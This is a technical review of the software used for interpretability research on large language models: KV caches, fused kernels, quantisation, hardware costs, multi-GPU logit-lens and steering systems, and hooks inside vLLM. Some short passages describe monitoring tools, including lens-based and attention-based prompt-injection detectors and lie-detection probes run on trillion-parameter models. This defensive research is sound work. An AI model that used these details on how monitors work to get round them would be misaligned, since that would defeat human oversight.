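Software that runs models quickly leaves out or merges steps that interpretability researchers want to see.

With a KV cache, a model processes the prompt once and afterwards only the newest token. A hook that runs during the tenth generated token has access to only that token's position and cannot read position 5, so researchers must save prompt activations during the first pass. Editing a prompt token also changes the keys and values that later layers store, and these continue to affect the text after the researcher removes the hook. A patched run that reuses the cache of an unpatched one mixes the two conditions. Turning the cache off avoids these problems, but the model must then reprocess the whole text for every new token.

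Fused kernels are GPU programs that do several steps in one. A fused attention kernel works through the text in small blocks and never writes the full attention pattern to memory, so a hook cannot read it. This saves a lot of memory, since one head's full pattern at 128,000 tokens would take 33 GB at 16 bits. Inference engines such as vLLM, which serve many requests at once, also merge the query, key and value matrices into one, so the module names in a researcher's script may not exist. These engines also mix tokens from different requests in the same batch. Researchers can switch to slower code that exposes values such as the attention pattern, but its rounding differs slightly.

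Quantisation compresses weights to 8 or 4 bits. At 4 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model fits on one 48 GB card. Each 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, which the software multiplies by stored scale factors, so the quantised model differs slightly from the original, and a probe trained on the 16-bit version may not give the same scores. A script that multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U or folds normalisation into the next matrix must first unpack the weights. Some quantised kernels also don't support gradients.

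Older tools can fail simply because they run out of memory. This happened on long texts when Desai and colleagues tried LogitLens4LLMs, an existing logit-lens tool, on several GPUs with models such as Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's weights alone need 64 GB at 16 bits, more than any one of their GPUs had.

### What size of model researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined which models interpretability papers used. They started with the 411 works that Ferrando and colleagues cite and were left with 184 after excluding surveys, library reports, papers without model experiments, papers from before 2019, and papers that used only closed, custom or non-transformer models. For each paper, they recorded the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. Among papers since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40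 per cent, although much better open-weight models were available.

They also found that the median released open-weight model had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median studied model in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as many in 2024. The researchers call this a growing disparity, but the ratio did not rise steadily, ranging from 4.8 to 67.7 in the years between. The sample comes from one survey's reading list, and the researchers estimated missing MMLU scores, mostly for models in the BERT family, from models of similar size.

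The survey covers the field up to 2024. Its 40 per cent threshold no longer separates small models from large ones, because Llama-3.1-8B, which fits on a consumer GPU, scores above 60 per cent. There seems to be no later count of model sizes across the whole field, but two newer counts cover parts of the question.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews studies of what language models know about syntax, up to July 2025. Four small, old models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT) account for 62 per cent of the results in its database. That figure covers all years since BERT appeared, so it is weak evidence of current practice, and the review notes a move towards a broader selection of models.

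*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Most rest on correlations, and most of the findings made by changing something inside a model concern models with open weights. Llama, GPT and Mistral models are the most studied. The catalogue measures access to models rather than their size. A language model extracted the findings from only about the top 15 per cent of papers, as ranked by an automatic relevance score.

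Some researchers still used GPT-2 small in 2026, and not always because they lacked hardware. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used it for three of its circuit tasks while running on nodes of H100s, cards that typically have about 160 times the memory this model needs. The study compares circuits found by algorithms with reference circuits from earlier work, so it needs models that already have reference circuits. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues infer from their survey that engineering and infrastructure may hold researchers back. That is plausible, but some of the gap comes from researchers choosing models that others have already analysed.

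### Money, engineering and closed weights

In January 2026, Schacht put the price of a cloud GPU instance with enough memory for serious interpretability work at $2 to $8 an hour, or $400 to $1,600 a month at eight hours a day. He develops a library for Apple computers and cites these prices as a reason to buy one, and he doesn't quote named providers. If his range is for one card, running a 405-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on sixteen cards would cost $32 to $128 an hour, or $6,400 to $25,600 for the same month of work, which few students or unfunded researchers could pay.

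It is hard to say how many academics have access to such hardware, because the evidence is mostly single cases. Desai and colleagues, at Stevens Institute of Technology, had one machine with four GPUs. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) thanks RunPod, a cloud provider, for donated computing. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues judge that laboratories with 80 GB GPUs can study models of up to 70 billion parameters, and that studying anything larger is much more complex and expensive. They cite a 530-billion-parameter model that needs 1 TB of GPU memory, spread over several machines, just to load.

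A laboratory that can pay for the GPUs still has to adapt its experiment to the way the model is split across them, and it may have to do this again for each new engine and model family. Shared software can reduce this work because everyone can use one group's solution.

More money or better software won't give outside researchers access to closed weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a key limitation of their system is that it can't be used on models such as GPT-4 or Claude, though they argue that companies could offer the same kind of access without releasing their parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that is right, outsiders who can run the largest open models can study systems nearly as capable as the best closed ones, though they still can't examine the closed systems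 that companies deploy.

### How far small models go

Much interpretability research doesn't need a large model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, an April 2026 study by Jayadev Billa, a researcher with no institution or outside funding, covers more than a dozen models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. He ran everything on one RTX 3090 Ti, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory. The main experiments took about 4 GPU-hours, which would cost about $32 at the top of Schacht's range. The analysis of which concepts respond to steering took about 2 more GPU-hours per model.

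Researchers often steer at the middle layer, but when Billa tried this to turn completions about London into completions about Paris, it had no effect on either of the two models he tested. Steering at the layer selected by his score worked on both. He also found that a smaller model can screen concepts for a larger one. Scores from Qwen-1.5B predicted how strongly the same concepts would steer Llama-8B, with a correlation of 0.85.

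Small models also allow exhaustive tests. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that Stanford researchers trained from different random seeds. Each has 144 attention heads, so the study could test every head and all 10,296 pairs in each model. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, which form about 13 million pairs. Developers also rarely release several training runs of a large model. Trott adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, since what gets trained depends on research and commercial interests.

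Some Apple computers can hold large models on one machine because their processors share a single pool of memory, up to 512 GB. Researchers don't have to split the model or copy activations from one memory to another. By the arithmetic above, a 405-billion-parameter model fits at 8 bits, and a trillion-parameter model fits at 4 bits with 12 GB to spare. Researchers can read and change activations on these machines with Schacht's library, mlxterp, whose examples use a model with 1 billion parameters. Large dense models run slowly, however, because the processor must read all the weights for each new token. At 800 GB per second, a 405 GB model needs at least half a second per token, which is tolerable for a few prompts but too slow for thousands of patching runs.

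Even within Billa's range of model sizes, the correlation between his score and the effect of steering rose across five Pythia models, from 0.42 at 160 million parameters to 0.86 at 6.9 billion. Someone who had only the smallest model would have concluded that the method barely works. Billa tested no model above 8 billion parameters and used only tasks with one-token answers, and he warns that the score's thresholds may need adjusting for larger models.

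Larger models aren't always harder to interpret. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares three types of circuit in six models and finds that attention design predicts a circuit's compactness better than model size does. In models whose attention heads share keys and values, a common way to shrink the KV cache, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads. In models of similar size without this sharing, circuits were more spread out and harder to disable. Six models are too few to separate the effect of attention design from other differences between model families, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings from GPT-2, whose heads don't share keys and values, carry over to newer models.

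Experiments on small models can't show whether a large model uses the same mechanism, and they don't help researchers study behaviours reported only in the largest models. Billa cites one comparison with a frontier model. Anthropic's researchers found 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are represented as linear directions and affect its behaviour. These were concentrated in the middle to late layers, which fits Billa's own results, but outside researchers can't repeat the experiment without access to Claude's weights.

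## A single-pass recipe for the logit lens and steering on several GPUs

In April 2026, Desai, Huang and Zhu published a system that applies the logit lens and adds steering vectors while a model spread over several GPUs generates text. Their design is simple enough to rebuild from a description, and it avoids most of the memory and time that a naive logit lens needs. Their published measurements are less dependable, because several of them contradict each other.

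### Wrap, record, project

The first stage splits the model with DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for running models on several GPUs. Users once had to specify, for each architecture, the matrices after which the GPUs add up their partial results. According to DeepSpeed's *Automatic Tensor Parallelism for HuggingFace Models*, the library now finds these matrices automatically in about fifty model families, including Llama and Qwen3. GPT-2, which many interpretability papers use, is on the list of unsupported models.

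Desai and colleagues then put a wrapper around the parts of each layer. Each wrapper calls the original module with the same arguments, saves the output, and can add a vector to it before passing it on. In *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* (2023), Nina Panickssery used wrappers in the same way to decode the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after each. A reader who tried to repeat her numbers by hand failed at first because he had skipped the normalisation before attention. Wang's *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) credits her code and extends the approach to Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5.

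A wrapper around a whole attention or MLP module receives the complete output vector, because the GPUs have already added their partial results. DeepSpeed starts one copy of the script per GPU, so the wrapper adds a steering vector on every GPU, as it should. But if the wrapper records the output, four GPUs would save four identical copies. *vLLM Lens*, a tool for a faster engine, avoids this by recording on only one GPU.

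In the second stage, the model generates text, and the wrappers save only the newest token's activations at each step. With a KV cache, this leaves out only the prompt tokens before the last one, because the whole prompt passes through the model in the first step. The recipe therefore couldn't reproduce the reading at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower example unless researchers saved that position separately.

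In the third stage, after the text is complete, the program normalises the saved vectors, multiplies them by the output matrix W_U in large batches and keeps the highest-scoring tokens. The following sketch does this for the residual stream after each layer. It uses `model` and `tok` from the three-neuron script and leaves out DeepSpeed.

```python
import torch

layers = model.model.layers
store = [[] for _ in layers]

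def keep_newest(i):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        store[i].append(h[0, -1].detach().cpu())    # newest token only
    return hook

handles = [l.register_forward_hook(keep_newest(i)) for i, l in enumerate(layers)]
prompt = tok("The truth is the", return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
try:
    model.generate(**prompt, max_new_tokens=1500, do_sample=False)
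finally:
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()

readings = []
with torch.no_grad():
    for rows in store:                              # one layer at a time
        h = torch.stack(rows).to(model.lm_head.weight.device)
        logits = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(h)).float()
        log_z = logits.logsumexp(-1, keepdim=True)  # whole vocabulary
        top = logits.topk(3)
        readings.append((top.indices, (top.values - log_z).exp()))
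```

The line that computes `log_z` departs from the published recipe, for reasons given below.

### How much memory the recording takes

The number of values to store is the number of tokens T times the vector length d, times the number of layers, times the number of activation types. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. For 1,500 tokens at 2 bytes per number, one activation type takes

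1,500 × 8,192 × 80 × 2 bytes = 1.97 GB

Desai and colleagues record the attention output, the MLP output and the output of the whole block. Applying W_U immediately and keeping all the logits instead would make each vector 15.7 times as long, going from 8,192 numbers to 128,256, one for each entry in Llama's vocabulary.

| What the program keeps for 1,500 tokens | One type | Three types |
|---|---|---|
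| Activations | 1.97 GB | 5.9 GB |
| Logits for the whole vocabulary | 30.8 GB | 92.3 GB |
| Three top tokens and their scores (6 bytes each) | 2.2 MB | 6.5 MB |

The 70-billion-parameter model leaves about 13 GB free on each of the four cards. All the activations fit into that space on a single card, but the full logits would not fit on all four together, so the third stage has to work in batches. Processing one layer and one type at a time produces 0.38 GB of logits, which the program can discard after picking out the top tokens.

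Desai and colleagues claim that their design choices reduce activation memory by up to seven times, but none of their tables supports this. Storing activations instead of logits doesn't explain the figure either, since it reduces memory by a factor of 16 for Llama-3.1-70B and 31 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors are half as long. The claim must rest on some other comparison.

### Why the projection waits until the end

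Projecting every vector immediately and keeping only its top three tokens would take far less memory than keeping activations, but it would be slow. W_U for the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 2.1 GB, and each new token yields 240 vectors (80 layers times three types). If every wrapper multiplies its own vector by W_U, the GPUs read that matrix 240 times per token, or 504 GB in total. An RTX A6000, the card used in these experiments, can read 768 GB per second from its memory. Even with the matrix split evenly over four cards, the reading alone would take 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as Desai and colleagues report for the entire step.

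After generation, the program can multiply all 1,500 vectors from one layer and type by W_U in one operation, so it reads W_U 240 times in the whole run instead of 240 times per token. It still has to do about 3.6 times as many multiplications as in generating the text, but GPUs are very efficient at multiplying large batches.

The lens readings are available only after the text is finished, so an experiment can't use them to start steering at the moment a certain token appears in layer 40. Desai and colleagues describe their system as giving real-time control, which holds for steering that the researcher schedules in advance. A researcher could instead collect the 240 vectors of each token and project them together before the next token. By the same arithmetic, this would add one read of W_U per step, or 2.1 GB on top of the 140 GB of weights that the GPUs read anyway.

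Saved activations also have uses that saved tokens don't. A researcher can later run a probe on them, or a better lens. In August 2026 Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, trained 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B, six for almost every layer. Each lens applies a learned correction to the activation before the usual output step. A full correction matrix for vectors of 8,192 numbers would have 67 million parameters. Theirs has the form

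I + (α/r) · B · A

where I leaves the vector as it is, and A and B are thin matrices with an inner dimension r of 64. This takes about 1.1 million parameters per lens.

They tested whether the layer-by-layer predictions could reveal prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a text. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the detector built on trained lenses scored 0.80 and the one built on the plain logit lens scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On SciQ, another science set, the scores were 0.67 and 0.56. Neither detector is good on SciQ, but the gaps are large enough to matter to anyone monitoring a 70-billion-parameter model with the plain lens.

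### Percentages among three tokens

Desai and colleagues show their readings as a heatmap with the top three tokens for each layer, shaded by probability. They compute those probabilities among the top tokens only. Suppose the three highest logits are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax over these three gives the first token

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 67%

Suppose the other 128,253 tokens all have a logit of −3. Each is very unlikely, but together they add 6,385 to the denominator, so the first token's real probability is 7.39 / 6,396, or about 0.1 per cent. The heatmap therefore shows a strong preference for one token at a layer where the probability is actually spread across the whole vocabulary.

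The true probability is the published one multiplied by the share of total probability that the top k tokens hold, which is 0.17 per cent in the example. This share is usually high in the last layers and low in the early ones, so the inflation changes with depth and can distort the trend that a logit-lens plot is meant to show. Entropy, a common measure of a prediction's uncertainty, is also affected, because it can't exceed 1.1 (in natural units) among three tokens, compared with 11.8 for the full vocabulary.

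The fix adds little computation or storage. The program already computes every logit to find the top three, so it can sum the exponentials of all the logits in the same pass and store the logarithm of the sum, as the sketch above does. This takes 4 bytes per reading, or 1.4 MB for the 1,500-token run. Pettyjohn and colleagues compute the same sum without holding all the logits in memory at once. They project onto one part of the vocabulary at a time, add its contribution to a running total and discard those logits.

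They also measured how truncation affects the training of a lens on GPT-2 small, using the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's own, which is zero when the two agree. Training on only the 512 most likely tokens raised the divergence from 0.043 to 0.050 in the last layer and from 1.02 to 1.63 in the first four layers. Training a lens isn't the same as displaying one, but the divergence rose most where one would expect, in the layers whose predictions are spread over many tokens.

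The shortcut sometimes does little harm. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applies the logit lens to models that answer A or B to judge whether a news item is fake. It measures calibration error, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy, first using probabilities over the whole vocabulary and then using probabilities over just the two letters. The two measurements differed by at most about 0.05. Every large effect appeared in both, and only one small effect changed sign. The comparison mainly concerns the upper layers, where the model has narrowed its prediction to the answer letters. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word.

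Desai and colleagues may have taken the shortcut from *LogitLens4LLMs*, the tool they compare their work with. Its README, which Wang publishes as zhenyu-02, shows a sample output for "The cat sat on the". At layer 15, the attention output gives "mat" 85 per cent, "floor" 12 and "carpet" 3. Each of the five readings in the sample adds up to exactly 100, as it would if the software normalised over three tokens, whereas Wang's paper defines the probabilities over the full vocabulary.

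The heatmap's second limitation is that its attention and MLP rows don't show how strongly a component pushed the model towards a token. The final normalisation divides each vector by its own size, so two attention outputs that point in the same direction get nearly the same percentages, even if one is a hundred times smaller and hardly changes the residual stream. A dark cell in these rows therefore shows only which token the component favours. To measure how strongly the component pushed the model, researchers need to compute its direct effect on the logits, using the scale from the actual final residual stream.

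### Where the speed-up comes from

Desai and colleagues ran five models on four RTX A6000 cards: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4, 14 and 32 billion. They timed three runs of each setting. Throughput ranged from 16.7 to 27.8 tokens per second. In several places they give a range of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but no figure in their runtime table is close to 100.

The paper compares its system with a baseline, its own reimplementation of LogitLens4LLMs, on Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline ran at about 0.6 tokens per second and the system at 20 to 25, which makes the system 33 to 42 times faster. The paper attributes the baseline's slowness to running the model again for each layer, and the numbers fit this explanation. One pass in the system takes 40 to 50 milliseconds, so 32 passes, one for each of the model's layers, would take 1.3 to 1.6 seconds. The baseline needed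 about 1.7 seconds per token.

Nearly all of the gain thus comes from reading every layer in one pass, which ordinary hooks have always allowed. Wang describes wrappers that intercept four points in each layer and claims a low overhead, but gives no timings, so the repeated passes may come from the reimplementation. Tensor parallelism probably contributes little here, because Llama-3.1-8B fits on one of these cards, and a single card could in principle read its weights 48 times per second. A fairer test would have compared the system with one-pass hooks on a single GPU and, for larger models, with the layers split across GPUs. The baseline ran out of memory on the larger models, so there is no measured speed-up for any model that needs several GPUs.

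The timings for the 70-billion-parameter model are hard to reconcile with the hardware. To generate a token, each card must read its share of the weights, which sets a minimum time. The next table compares that minimum, assuming 16-bit weights and one text at a time, with the times Desai and colleagues report.

| Model | Minimum per token | Reported per token | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
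| Qwen3-4B | 3 ms | 36 ms | 33 ms |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 ms | 40 to 50 ms | 35 to 45 ms |
| Qwen3-14B | 9 ms | 48 ms | 39 ms |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 ms | 60 ms | 39 ms |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46 ms | 50 ms | 4 ms |

"Everything else" includes communication between the GPUs, attention, the hooks and Python overhead. It should grow with the number of layers, and Llama-3.1-70B has the most. Yet it takes 33 milliseconds or more in the four smaller models and would take 4 milliseconds in Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B is also faster than Qwen3-32B, which has fewer than half as many parameters. Desai and colleagues take the similar speeds as a sign that throughput hardly depends on the architecture.

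The paper gives the duration of the 1,500-token run on this model as 75 seconds in the text, 61.3 seconds in the table and about 60 seconds in the conclusion. The same table row lists 20 tokens per second, which agrees only with 75 seconds. Reading the weights 1,500 times takes at least 68 seconds on these cards, so the two shorter times are impossible if the set-up was as described. They would be possible if the weights were compressed or if the 1,500 tokens included a long prompt.

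One caption still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results". Authors often fill tables with placeholders, and these authors may have replaced the values and forgotten to delete the note. But together with timings that approach or exceed the hardware's limit, the note is a good reason to check the 70-billion-parameter figures before planning a project around them. One run of the released code on four such cards would resolve most of the doubt.

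### Measuring how well a vector steers

The steering test follows a method from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They give a model questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows a trait such as a willingness to accept correction. For each question they take the residual stream at the answer letter, once with the trait's answer filled in and once with the other. The average difference between the two is the steering vector. They then add the vector to the last token's activation at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and at each strength they measure

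propensity = logit of the trait's answer − logit of the other answer

Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these seven points. A slope of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means it has the opposite of the intended effect.

Desai and colleagues fit one line per prompt and average the slopes. For the same prompts and strengths, this gives the same mean as fitting one line to the averages. Two other changes prevent a direct comparison with Tan and colleagues' slopes. The vector has length one, whereas Tan and colleagues keep the length of the average difference, so a strength of 1 means something different in each study. The place of the intervention differs too. Desai and colleagues add the vector after the normalisation that precedes the MLP, which turns the layer's second step into

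x′ = m + MLP(LN(m) + αv)

The vector affects the residual stream only through the MLP's output. They found this better than adding it before the normalisation. They call this location "post-LayerNorm", which is easy to misread because the normalisation is named `post_attention_layernorm` in Llama's code and comes before the MLP. Anyone reproducing the experiment needs the module's name as well as the phrase.

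Here are the published slopes, with each model's number of layers added:

| Model | Layers in the model | Layer steered | Average slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 35 | 0.68 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 62 | 0.07 | 0.180 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 35 | 0.72 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 35 | 0.55 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 35 | 0.49 | 0.019 |

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it has no layer 35 or 62. The first two rows may belong to the 70-billion-parameter model, which has both layers, but then that model would have two different slopes at layer 35. The main result, a mean slope of 0.702 across the evaluated datasets, doesn't follow from the table, where the four slopes at layer 35 average 0.61. The 0.702 is close to the 0.70 given in the text for Llama-3.1-70B alone, though the table lists 0.72 for that model.

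Desai and colleagues conclude that steering works best in the middle of a model. Layer 35 is near the middle of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B but close to the end of Qwen3-14B. Tan and colleagues provide better evidence for the same conclusion. They tried every layer on held-out questions before choosing layer 13 of 32 for Llama-2-7B and layer 21 of 40 for Qwen-1.5-14B.

Desai and colleagues also write that raising the propensity by 0.3 takes a strength of about 0.35 at layer 35 and 4 to 6.5 at deeper layers. With a slope of 0.70, the strength at layer 35 should be 0.43. The values for deeper layers are far outside the tested range, and the analysis excluded strengths above 1.5 because the effect levels off and the text gets worse. These values look like linear extrapolations from slopes such as 0.07, which are unreliable where the effect is known to level off.

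*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) argues that even a correct slope, if measured only up to a steering strength of 1.5, can't separate how large an effect a vector can achieve from how much of the vector it takes. Two vectors could raise the propensity at the same rate up to 1.5, and so have identical slopes, even if one stops working beyond that point and the other keeps working up to 5.

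Averages can also hide prompts on which steering backfires. If four fifths of the prompts had a slope of 1 and the rest a slope of −0.5, the mean would be 0.70. Tan and colleagues found that almost half of the questions moved the wrong way on many of the datasets that were hardest to steer. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the trait's answer was A or B, even though they had balanced the letters when they built the vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the share of inputs that move in the wrong direction alongside the slope. Desai and colleagues could have done the same from their per-prompt lines. Their table omits the standard deviations mentioned in its caption, and the p-values only test whether the average changes between the two extremes.

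### Using the lens to choose where to steer

When a system reads and steers in the same run, researchers can use the readings to decide where to intervene. Panickssery did this with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Using the lens, she first saw tokens related to the question at layer 14. She then mixed in attention activations from the words "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette". Doing this at layer 14 made the model answer Paris, while doing it one layer earlier produced only a vague sentence about a popular city. Billa's result with the logit-lens score, on more than a dozen models, also suggests that readings can help researchers choose where to intervene.

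Pettyjohn and colleagues found a case where the readings were a poor guide to steering. They looked for toxic tokens among those predicted from six types of activation in an 8-billion-parameter model, then subtracted a toxic direction from each type. The more visible toxicity was in a type, the less the intervention tended to help (a rank correlation of −0.43). MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, but changing them reduced the toxicity of the model's text the most. Changing MLP inputs, which had looked very toxic, made the text more toxic.

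These findings are compatible, since Panickssery and Billa compared layers and Pettyjohn and colleagues compared types of activation. The correlation is also a weak basis for a general rule because it covers only six types. But the toxicity result is directly relevant to this recipe, because Desai and colleagues inject their vectors at the MLP's input, where the toxicity intervention backfired. Desai and colleagues' vectors are of a different kind and serve a different purpose, so they may not backfire. The recipe's wrappers already reach the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, so a researcher can test all of these locations on a few held-out prompts before choosing one.

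## Adding interpretability to fast inference engines

Desai and colleagues' system generates about 20 tokens per second. At that rate, collecting activations from 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about seven hours. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang finish such jobs much sooner because they process many texts at once. Several groups have built tools that read and change activations inside these engines, and each tool must match activations to the texts they came from.

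### Many requests in one forward pass

An engine can read the model's weights once and use them for a hundred texts in little more time than for one, so engines combine requests into batches. With continuous batching, also known as dynamic batching, the engine forms a new batch for every forward pass, and a new request can join as soon as another finishes. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes the result as a single tensor with one row per token. The prompt tokens of new requests sit next to the newest tokens of texts that the model is already writing. Engines also split long prompts into chunks, so the activations from one document may arrive over several passes, as Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains.

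Ordinary hooks index this layout incorrectly. In the logit-lens sketch above, `h[0, -1]` selects the vector for the newest token in the first text. The engine's tensor has no separate dimension for texts, so the same expression returns a single number, the last entry of the first token's vector.

vLLM also keeps the residual stream in two parts, which a hook has to add together, according to *VERS* (2026), a study that steers models inside vLLM. A layer returns its MLP's output and the rest of the stream as separate tensors. A hook that takes `output[0]`, as the sketch does, would record the MLP output under the name of the residual stream. Simple steering still works, because the engine adds the two parts later and the vector can go into either one.

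CUDA graphs cause a different problem, because PyTorch hooks don't run when the engine replays a graph. Normally the CPU starts each small GPU program separately. *CoRun* (2026) describes how an engine can instead record the whole sequence once and replay it with one command, as long as tensor shapes and memory addresses stay the same. The engine records graphs for a few batch sizes and pads smaller batches, so 31 tokens can run in a graph made for 32. The replay skips hooks because they are Python code on the CPU, so developers of interpretability tools must either turn CUDA graphs off or record their own operations as part of the graph.

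Turning off CUDA graphs slows generation more on some cards than on others. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that the graphs made Qwen-2.5-7B 26 per cent faster on an H100 when it generated one text at a time, but only 3 per cent faster on an L4, a cheaper card with much slower memory. Engines commonly use the graphs to generate text but not to read prompts, so researchers who only need activations from existing texts lose little speed without them.

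### How vLLM-Lens finds one request's activations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released vLLM-Lens in April 2026. It is a plugin, so researchers keep their usual vLLM code and add options to individual requests. One option lists the layers to record, and another supplies steering vectors with their layers, token positions and strengths. The package page, *vLLM Lens*, describes what happens next:

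1. The plugin takes these options out of the request, attaches hooks if none are in place, and sends the steering vectors to vLLM's worker processes, usually one per GPU.
2. During each forward pass, the hooks look up two records that vLLM already keeps: the order of the requests in the batch and the row at which each one starts.
3. The hooks add the steering vector to the right rows on every GPU that shares the layer. They copy activations on only one of these GPUs. The copies go to the computer's ordinary memory, where the plugin compresses them without loss.
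4. When the text is complete, the plugin collects its activations, removes any that belong to tokens past the end of the text, and returns the rest with the answer.

Suppose three requests share a forward pass on two GPUs. Request A is a new prompt of five tokens, B is a text the model is already generating, and C is a new prompt of three tokens. A researcher wants to steer and record only C.

| Rows | Request | Tokens in this pass | On GPU 0 | On GPU 1 |
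|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | A | Whole prompt | No change | No change |
| 5 | B | Newest token | No change | No change |
| 6 to 8 | C | Whole prompt | Add αv, then copy | Add αv |

vLLM's list of starting rows is [0, 5, 6, 9], so C occupies the rows from 6 up to but not including 9. In the next pass each request contributes one token, the list becomes [0, 1, 2, 3], and C is in row 2. If A then finishes and no new request arrives, C moves to row 1. The hooks must therefore look up the rows again in every pass. In simplified code:

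```python
for i, request in enumerate(req_ids):             # ["A", "B", "C"]
    rows = slice(query_start_loc[i], query_start_loc[i + 1])
    if request in steering:                       # on every GPU
        hidden[rows] += steering[request]
    if request in recording and tp_rank == 0:     # on one GPU
        saved[request].append((hidden + residual)[rows].cpu())
```

Because this version steers before it records, the saved activations include the steering vector.

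Requests can still affect each other through prefix caching. When a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, an engine can reuse the earlier prompt's keys and values. If a researcher steers one request and then sends the same prompt without steering as a control, the control may start from steered keys and values. The engine also doesn't run the reused tokens through the layers again, so there are no new activations to record for them. Blum and colleagues report a related limitation of their tool, OrigaMI, which can't run different interpretability code on requests that share a cached prefix. Unless a tool's documentation covers this case, it is safest to turn prefix caching off for such comparisons.

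vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream. The three-neuron experiment needs a hook inside the MLP, so a researcher would have to edit the plugin's source code. *vLLM Lens* acknowledges that the tool gives up flexibility for speed and recommends nnsight or TransformerLens to people who need more access.

### Running probes on a trillion-parameter model

The Institute's developers wanted to study behaviours that had appeared in very large open models but not smaller ones. They tested vLLM-Lens by running three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing dialogues, using machines with four H100 GPUs each. The last column converts their times to GPU-hours.

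| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 | 0.07 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 | 0.90 |
| GLM 5 (8-bit) | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 | 1.91 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 | 1.18 |

Probing the model is cheap once it is running. If the $2 to $8 an hour that Schacht quotes is the price of one GPU, the Kimi run would cost between $2.40 and $9.50. The developers don't say whether the times include loading the weights, which can take longer than an evaluation this short. A researcher also needs access to 16 connected GPUs.

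Sixteen 80 GB GPUs can't hold a trillion parameters at 16 bits, so the largest model must have run with compressed weights. Its probes may therefore not transfer to other precisions.

Collecting data to train a sparse autoencoder takes far more computing than running a few probes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, recorded one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model, on 3 billion tokens. Its engineers modified SGLang to do this. Because they ran only existing texts through the model, they could leave out support for CUDA graphs. They recorded the residual stream after the all-reduce, so they didn't have to reassemble vectors. Separate threads moved the activations off the GPU while the model processed the next batch.

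Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. At that speed, processing 3 billion tokens takes about 60 hours on one machine or six hours on ten, which is 476 GPU-hours either way. The compressed activations filled about 33 TB of disk space. A company or a well-funded laboratory can afford this much compute and storage, but most students cannot.

### Tools that reach more of the model

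On 31 August 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, released interp-engine, the software it runs on. The engine uses vLLM by default and offers 34 standard hook points with the same names in every supported architecture. According to the announcement, *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026), these include points in models with several parallel residual streams. A diagram of each major architecture shows where the points are and provides the code to read them.

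The project also has a GPU sizer, which estimates the smallest hardware set-up an experiment needs from the user's choice of model, hook points and backend. It also shows how memory divides up and how many requests can run at once. In Lin's example, the user wants the residual stream and attention points of Qwen 3.6-27B and chooses the fastest backend, which needs extra memory. The weights alone take 54 GB at 16 bits, so an 80 GB card would leave 26 GB for the KV cache and everything else.

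IBM's vLLM-Hook uses configuration files, which researchers can share, to specify a model and what to record or change in it. The example in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 attention heads in IBM's Granite model. Code that runs inside vLLM, called a worker, saves those heads' queries and keys, and a separate analyzer computes the attention weights from them. This works even with fused attention kernels. A detector for prompt injections then checks how strongly the heads attend to the original instruction.

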